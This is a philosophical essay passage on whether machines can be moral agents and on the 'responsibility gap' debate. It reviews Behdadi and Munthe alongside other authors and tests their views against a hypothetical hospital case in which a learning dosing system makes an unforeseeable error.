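Unlike Tigard and Champagne, Gogoshin discusses Behdadi and Munthe, and reports them as finding the standard and functionalist views not only confused but "hopelessly irreconcilable". The charge of irreconcilability is misleading, since they suspected that many positions conflict less than their defenders believe, and it was not their reason for recommending a new question. Gogoshin also describes the new question as how far machines should become part of society. This is broader than what Behdadi and Munthe asked, because a machine can be part of society in some sense without anyone having to decide whether to accept its apologies.

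Gogoshin writes in a footnote to this passage that the proposed shift "seems right headed", because people would still have to decide what to do with robots even if robots clearly could not meet the criteria for moral agency. Gogoshin leaves that question largely open and does not investigate whether having robots in the moral community would be desirable. But Gogoshin later urges societies to agree on which roles robots should have after weighing the risks and benefits, which is much the same inquiry that Behdadi and Munthe proposed. Gogoshin therefore supports their question but also thinks that the old one, whether robots can meet the criteria for moral agency, has an answer.

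### Behdadi's practice-focused account

Behdadi's later work changes how the objection applies. In the 2021 paper, Behdadi holds that an entity is a moral agent because it takes part in a moral responsibility practice. Behdadi contrasts this view with accounts based on capacities such as conscious reflection, and uses it to argue that dogs and their relatives are moral agents.

The evidence comes from observations of dogs playing. In one, a dog called Jethro bit another, Zeke, too hard, and play stopped for a moment. Jethro then bowed, as dogs do to show that they want to play. Behdadi interprets Zeke's reaction as a demand for an explanation and Jethro's bow as an excuse or apology. Dogs also avoid or chase off playmates who keep cheating, and they are lenient with young dogs, much as people are with children.

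Taking part in these practices requires more than being blamed. A participant must be able to recognise norms and make them its own, react when others break them, and understand and respond to reactions to its own conduct. This answers the worry about the village, since the two-year-olds are not participants however much the adults scold them. For the same reason, a chatbot does not become a moral agent just because its users swear at it.

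Behdadi's standard is also harder for a machine to meet than Gogoshin's. A driverless car that always obeyed traffic rules and gave way to pedestrians might meet Gogoshin's standard, at least within its role. But it would fail Behdadi's if it could not object to another driver's recklessness or respond to a pedestrian's complaint.

Some of the support for the claim about dogs would not carry over to machines. Behdadi argues that dogs keep to the rules of play even when breaking them would carry little risk, and that the best explanation is that they have internalised the rules, rather than that they only want to avoid unpleasant consequences. Behdadi adds that dogs and humans both live in groups and need ways to keep the peace, so similar behaviour probably has a similar function and mechanism. A language model that apologises consistently has no history of living in groups, and its training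 on human apologies is another possible explanation for its behaviour. Behdadi's 2023 thesis nonetheless holds that the practice-focused approach makes moral agency in AI more plausible than people commonly assume.

The account therefore meets the objection by bringing back much of the question that the 2020 paper urged philosophers to drop. Whether a machine can recognise norms and respond to criticism is a question about the machine, and the paper on animals argues from such facts to the conclusion that some animals *are* moral agents. This form of the question is more manageable, because people can study these abilities by watching how an entity deals with others, without first settling whether it has free will. But the abilities are still capacities, so the contrast between capacities and practices is less sharp than it first seems. Stenseke has since proposed a theory meant to bridge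 the two approaches.

Traditional views hold that deserving blame requires acting freely or knowingly, not just following norms. Behdadi replies that blame can be justified in other ways. It may work like a road sign that shows people which moves are allowed, or it may train individuals to become competent participants. Behdadi accepts that these justifications may not satisfy someone with traditional intuitions about control, so the disagreement about desert remains, and evidence about how dogs or machines behave could not settle it.

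The thesis's definition of moral agency as a competence is still hard to reconcile with its view that attributing moral agency is an ethical decision, because the bad effects of admitting a machine to a responsibility practice do not show that it lacks the competence. It would be more consistent to say that facts about a machine determine whether it *can* take part in the practice, while ethical reasons determine whether people should let it. An electricity company might have a program that recognises when a customer has been unfairly treated, objects to abuse and changes its conduct after criticism. A regulator could still forbid the company to let the program take the blame for wrong bills, without implying that the program was incapable of taking part in the practice.

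## The approach in the debate about responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine causes harm and neither it nor any human seems properly responsible. This can happen when a regulator forbids a company to blame its program and no human seems to be at fault either. Behdadi and Munthe think every proposal for dealing with such gaps raises ethical questions about how to divide responsibility between people and machines.

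### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the usual practice of holding a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what the machine does. A crane driver who drops a load because he ignored the manual is responsible. But if the brake fails in a way the manual gave no indication of, people hold the manufacturer responsible instead, because the driver did not have enough control.

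Matthias argued that machines that learn, such as those based on neural networks, upset this arrangement. Their behaviour depends partly on what they have learned in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict it, even in principle. He concluded that people cannot hold either morally responsible or legally liable for it. On most theories the machine is not responsible either. Matthias thought it unrealistic to stop using such machines, because much of their work is too complicated for machines with fixed programs. Society would therefore face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

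It is doubtful that being unable to predict a harm makes someone innocent of it. Someone who lets off fireworks beside a dry field cannot predict which barn will burn, but knows that one might. Johannes Himmelreich has similarly argued that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon may not control the harm it does but does control the risk of it. This argument covers reckless people but not those who took proper care and ran a risk worth running, and a responsibility gap is most plausible in their case.

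### Desert and social benefit

Behdadi and Munthe raise the problem of responsibility gaps by discussing views, such as Floridi and Sanders's, on which a machine can do wrong without being an appropriate target of blame. If its makers could not have predicted the wrong, they are not to blame either, so nobody is.

Several authors have proposed sharing the responsibility among the people involved, such as designers, users and investors. Some of them hold that a person takes on this responsibility only by agreeing to it. Behdadi and Munthe point out that the gap then seems to remain whenever nobody agrees. They suggest asking instead how the parties should divide the responsibility, whether voluntarily or because a state or regulator makes them.

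Behdadi and Munthe's main objection to relying on volunteers concerns desert, since declaring oneself responsible for another's wrong does not reduce what the wrongdoer deserves. If a surgeon operates drunk and the head of the department says "blame me", the surgeon deserves as much blame as before. Likewise, a volunteer could not take over the blame that a machine deserved. Anyone who wants volunteers to close the gap therefore needs an ethical argument against desert. Behdadi and Munthe complain that some authors avoid giving one by defining moral agency so that it does not imply blameworthiness. They think the same challenge remains if engineers respond by reprogramming the machine or training it with artificial guilt and remorse.

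This objection applies only to a machine that could deserve blame. If a machine did wrong the way a small child does, a desert theorist need not think it deserved blame, so a volunteer who took the blame would not be taking it from the machine. But the theorist would then ask what the volunteer had done to deserve it.

Coeckelbergh and Stahl avoid the gap differently, by proposing to hold machines responsible when this serves social goals. Matthias (2009) suggested in *From coder to creator* that Stahl's version, quasi-responsibility, might handle the gap. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether people should then also hold infants, or people with severe intellectual disabilities, responsible whenever this is useful. They also suspect that a machine fit for such treatment would show the features that normally lead people to see something as a moral agent, which would bring back the "as if" argument.

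A defender can answer that blaming a baby is useless because the baby cannot learn from it. This answer works if blame is useful only when it improves the one blamed, but then there is little reason to blame a machine that engineers could improve just as well by adjusting it. If other benefits count, such as calming an angry public, blaming a baby might sometimes have those benefits too. The defender could say that the baby would suffer and the machine would not. That is a good reason to treat them differently, but it concerns who can be wronged, so social benefit cannot be the whole justification for blame.

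### Nyholm's shared agency

Behdadi and Munthe cite Nyholm's work as an example of their approach. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), Nyholm argued that self-driving cars and military robots have fairly sophisticated forms of agency but do not act on their own. Humans start, supervise and manage what these machines do, so he describes the two as collaborating. According to the summary in *Instrumental Robots* (2020), such a machine pursues a goal within certain rules while some authority can stop it or take over control. Nyholm concluded that there is much less room for justified worry about responsibility gaps.

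De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replied that the worry remains when several people are involved but are not obviously collaborating. A car may depend on a manufacturer, a mapping company and an owner who have never dealt with each other. People could agree that the car does not act alone and still not know which of the three should answer for a crash.

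Nyholm is also a less clear example of the normative approach than Behdadi and Munthe suggest. They credit him with the idea that machines share both agency and responsibility with humans, but Semler reads him as denying that machines can bear moral responsibility. He also first asks what kind of agency the machines have and then draws conclusions about responsibility from the answer, the order that Behdadi and Munthe wanted to abandon. His work helps them mainly by raising the further question of how people should share responsibility when they collaborate with machines.

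### A hypothetical hospital case

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a learning system to set doses of a blood thinner. The system gives a man a dose that causes a serious bleed. Investigators find that it had learned a mistaken rule about patients with a very rare combination of test results, and that nobody could have foreseen this particular error. The developer had followed good practice, the hospital had checked the system's results every month, and the doctor on duty had approved the dose, which looked normal. Dosing errors have halved since the hospital introduced the system.

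Someone using the normative approach would ask how far each party should take part in the practices that follow such a harm:

- **Developer:** Should it have to explain the error publicly and pay compensation, even though it was not careless?
- **Hospital:** Should it apologise to the patient, and would having to do so make it monitor such systems more closely?
- **Doctor:** Should the patient expect her to justify a dose she had no reason to question, and would blaming her lead other doctors to override the system when it was right?
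- **System:** Should investigators ask for its reasons and give the answer any weight, and should anyone blame it as well as correct it?

Behdadi and Munthe's considerations about value, harm and social effects are relevant to all four. The fall in errors counts against penalties that would drive the developer out of business, while the patient's injury counts in favour of making somebody pay. If the staff began to say that the system had made the mistake, they might report errors more openly, but they might also stop checking doses. Behdadi and Munthe give no rule for weighing these considerations, so two hospital boards could accept the same facts, ask the same questions and reach opposite decisions about the doctor.

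Disciplining the doctor might make a thousand others more careful, but she did nothing wrong, so punishing her would be unjust on a desert theory. Behdadi and Munthe allow this objection without saying whether it outweighs the gain in safety. Separating the questions is still somewhat useful. For example, compensation does not require that anyone deserve blame, so the hospital could pay the patient at once and argue about blame later.

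### Whether being or holding responsible comes first

Philosophers would also disagree about whether the hospital case contains a gap at all. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2024), Oimann and Tollon trace such disagreements to an older one about whether being responsible or holding responsible comes first. They sorted seven authors accordingly:

| | Being responsible comes first | Holding responsible comes first |
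|---|---|---|
| There is a gap | Robert Sparrow, Heather Roff | No author found |
| There is no gap | John Danaher, Steven Kraaijeveld, Johannes Himmelreich | Daniel Tigard, Mark Coeckelbergh |

Sparrow, for instance, argues that an autonomous weapon could learn so much from experience that its programmers no longer controlled it, yet still lack the inner states that would make it responsible. Danaher is harder to place because his worry about a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but can find no suitable target, sounds like a claim about practices. Oimann and Tollon put him on the other side because he says an agent must have the right capacities to be a proper subject of blame.

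They say the position is empty because authors who start from practices expect those practices to adapt, and so see a gap as a practical challenge. Seven authors are too few to show that nobody could hold the position, and it does not seem incoherent. A community might excuse everyone who took proper care but also insist that someone must answer to the victim of every serious medical error. In the hospital case it could not do both, so its own practice would contain a gap.

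Oimann and Tollon do not cite Behdadi and Munthe, who would not fit easily anywhere in the table. Behdadi and Munthe are closest to Tigard and Coeckelbergh because they concentrate on practices, but they do not say what makes an agent responsible, and they take the gap more seriously. Oimann and Tollon complain that authors who start from practices dismiss Sparrow's problem on the grounds that people can solve it by adjusting their retributive reactions. Behdadi and Munthe's point about desert suggests why this dismissal is too quick. If people want retribution because wrongdoers deserve it, they need a reason to stop wanting it.

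Psychological studies have found that people are inclined to blame robots. Oimann and Tollon think this is the biggest problem for authors who put the practice of holding responsible first, since they would have to consider whether people should blame robots. Behdadi and Munthe can treat the finding as evidence that people do this, which leaves open whether they should. In the hospital case, it would be a warning that the developer might easily shift blame onto the system.

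### Wrongdoing without responsibility

Semler's thesis distinguishes two types of moral agent. A deontic moral agent can act wrongly, which requires at least the capacity for intentional action and a grasp of moral concepts. A responsible moral agent can also be blameworthy, which requires the ability to understand and respond to moral reasons. Semler thinks children can become deontic moral agents before they become responsible ones.

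On this view, a genuine gap requires an agent that can do wrong but cannot be responsible for it. If a bank manager puts a giraffe in charge of security and it takes the money, only the manager has acted wrongly, so there is no wrongful theft for anyone to answer for. But if officials put a child in charge of welfare payments and the child distributes them unfairly, the child has done something wrong for which nobody is responsible. The officials are still responsible for appointing the child. Semler suggests that their responsibility may make the gap unimportant, but that worse gaps could arise if many programmers together created a deontic moral agent and released it into society.

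The chapter does not cite Behdadi and Munthe, but it weakens their argument about desert. They thought that separating wrongdoing from blameworthiness had a philosophical drawback. In Semler's example, a man who is coerced into stealing a colleague's dog does wrong, but it would be reasonable not to hold him responsible. A desert theorist can accept this, and also that a child without much moral understanding does not deserve as much blame as an adult would. Desert theories need not imply that every wrongdoer deserves blame, so a machine could do wrong without deserving any.

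If Semler is right that existing AI systems, including large language models, cannot act intentionally, they are not moral agents of either type. If the same is true of the dosing system, it did nothing wrong, and there is no gap in Semler's sense. The patient would still want to know who would answer for his injury, and the board would still have to decide.

### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that responsibility gaps cannot exist. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but nobody can blame any human for it. They also assume that the machine is not a moral agent, so nobody can blame it either. But if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. It must therefore be possible to blame someone, which contradicts the definition.

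The argument depends heavily on that definition. Oimann and Tollon describe a gap as a case in which people want to hold someone responsible but standard theories imply that they cannot. Their description involves no contradiction, because people can want to blame someone even when blame is not fitting.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive when they explain why people see gaps too readily. Some harms are accidents for which nobody deserves blame. In other cases someone is indirectly to blame, as a drunk driver who could not brake in time is to blame for getting into the car. They extend indirect blame to "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who make it possible for a machine to act but do not operate it. They also think it is a mistake to ask how much blame a human would deserve for the same act, a comparison Semler includes in the definition of a gap. A machine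 that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and nobody finds it puzzling that a young child is not to blame.

They propose looking for control gaps instead. An agent has a control gap when its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, so that it exposes others to unacceptable risk. Enablers have a duty to prevent or close such gaps, and they can do so in four ways:

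- They can make the machine a moral agent, if that is possible.
- They can give its operators meaningful control, which includes understanding the machine well enough to step in effectively.
- They can build in safety barriers.
- They can restrict where and how it operates.

In the hospital case, nobody could have foreseen the particular error, but the developer knew that a learning system might go wrong with unusual patients. The developer could perhaps have made the system refer such patients to a doctor. If this was a reasonable precaution and the risk was unacceptable without it, there was a control gap, and the people who left it open are indirectly to blame for the bleed. If the risk was already acceptable, the bleed was an accident and nobody is to blame for it.

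Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do not cite Behdadi and Munthe but also replace a theoretical question with a practical one. The hospital would have to weigh the system's usefulness against its dangers to decide what risk is acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give no formula for this either, and add only that the standard may be stricter for machines than for humans. Unlike Behdadi and Munthe, they rely on a distinction between moral agents and other agents to decide whom people can blame.

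### Responsibility accepted in advance

In *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, Champagne and Tonkens (2023) defend one of the proposals that Behdadi and Munthe had criticised. Under this proposal, an autonomous robot must stay off until a person publicly accepts responsibility for whatever it does, which Champagne and Tonkens call giving a "blank check". They first made the proposal for military robots and now extend it to all autonomous robots. They cite Behdadi and Munthe's 2020 paper once, in a list of works that discuss the proposal, and do not reply to its argument about desert.

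Champagne and Tonkens argue that holding a person responsible is fairer than the alternatives if she consented before anyone knew what would happen. Choosing someone without her consent would frame her if done before the harm, or make her a scapegoat if done afterwards. Someone who volunteers after the harm is a martyr, and her offer comes too late to prevent anything. They also reject blaming the robot as if it cared. In 1386 the people of Falaise in France dressed a pig in a man's clothes and hanged it for harming infants. Champagne and Tonkens think that such a punishment may satisfy the public but is only mock justice, especially if the owner escapes punishment.

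Another of Champagne and Tonkens's examples supports Behdadi and Munthe's argument about desert. Champagne and Tonkens say that nobody can take responsibility for what the Pope does tomorrow, because the Pope is already responsible for his own actions. Their proposal therefore works only if the robot is not responsible itself, and they think that a robot without feelings is not a proper target of blame.

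It is still unclear what the volunteer has done to deserve blame. Max Kiener objects that a faultless person cannot become blameworthy just by declaring that she accepts blame. Champagne and Tonkens answer that she is indirectly at fault, because she switched on a machine that she knew might do harm. This is convincing if the risk was unreasonable. But if the dosing system has halved errors, switching it on was probably the right decision, and it is hard to see what fault remains. More plausibly, the volunteer owes the patient an apology and compensation because she promised to answer for the system.

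The hospital would also have to decide who should sign. Champagne and Tonkens require consent, but allow that someone can give it by taking a job whose terms include this responsibility. A junior doctor might sign because every hospital in the region demanded it, while the developer, which could do more to prevent errors, signed nothing. Behdadi and Munthe would ask who ought to take responsibility, and they leave open the possibility of a state imposing it. Champagne and Tonkens consider it unjust to impose responsibility on someone who has not agreed, so without a volunteer the system would have to stay off, even if dosing errors then doubled. They suggest that less autonomous machines could provide most or all of the benefits, but the hospital would have to test this claim before relying on it.
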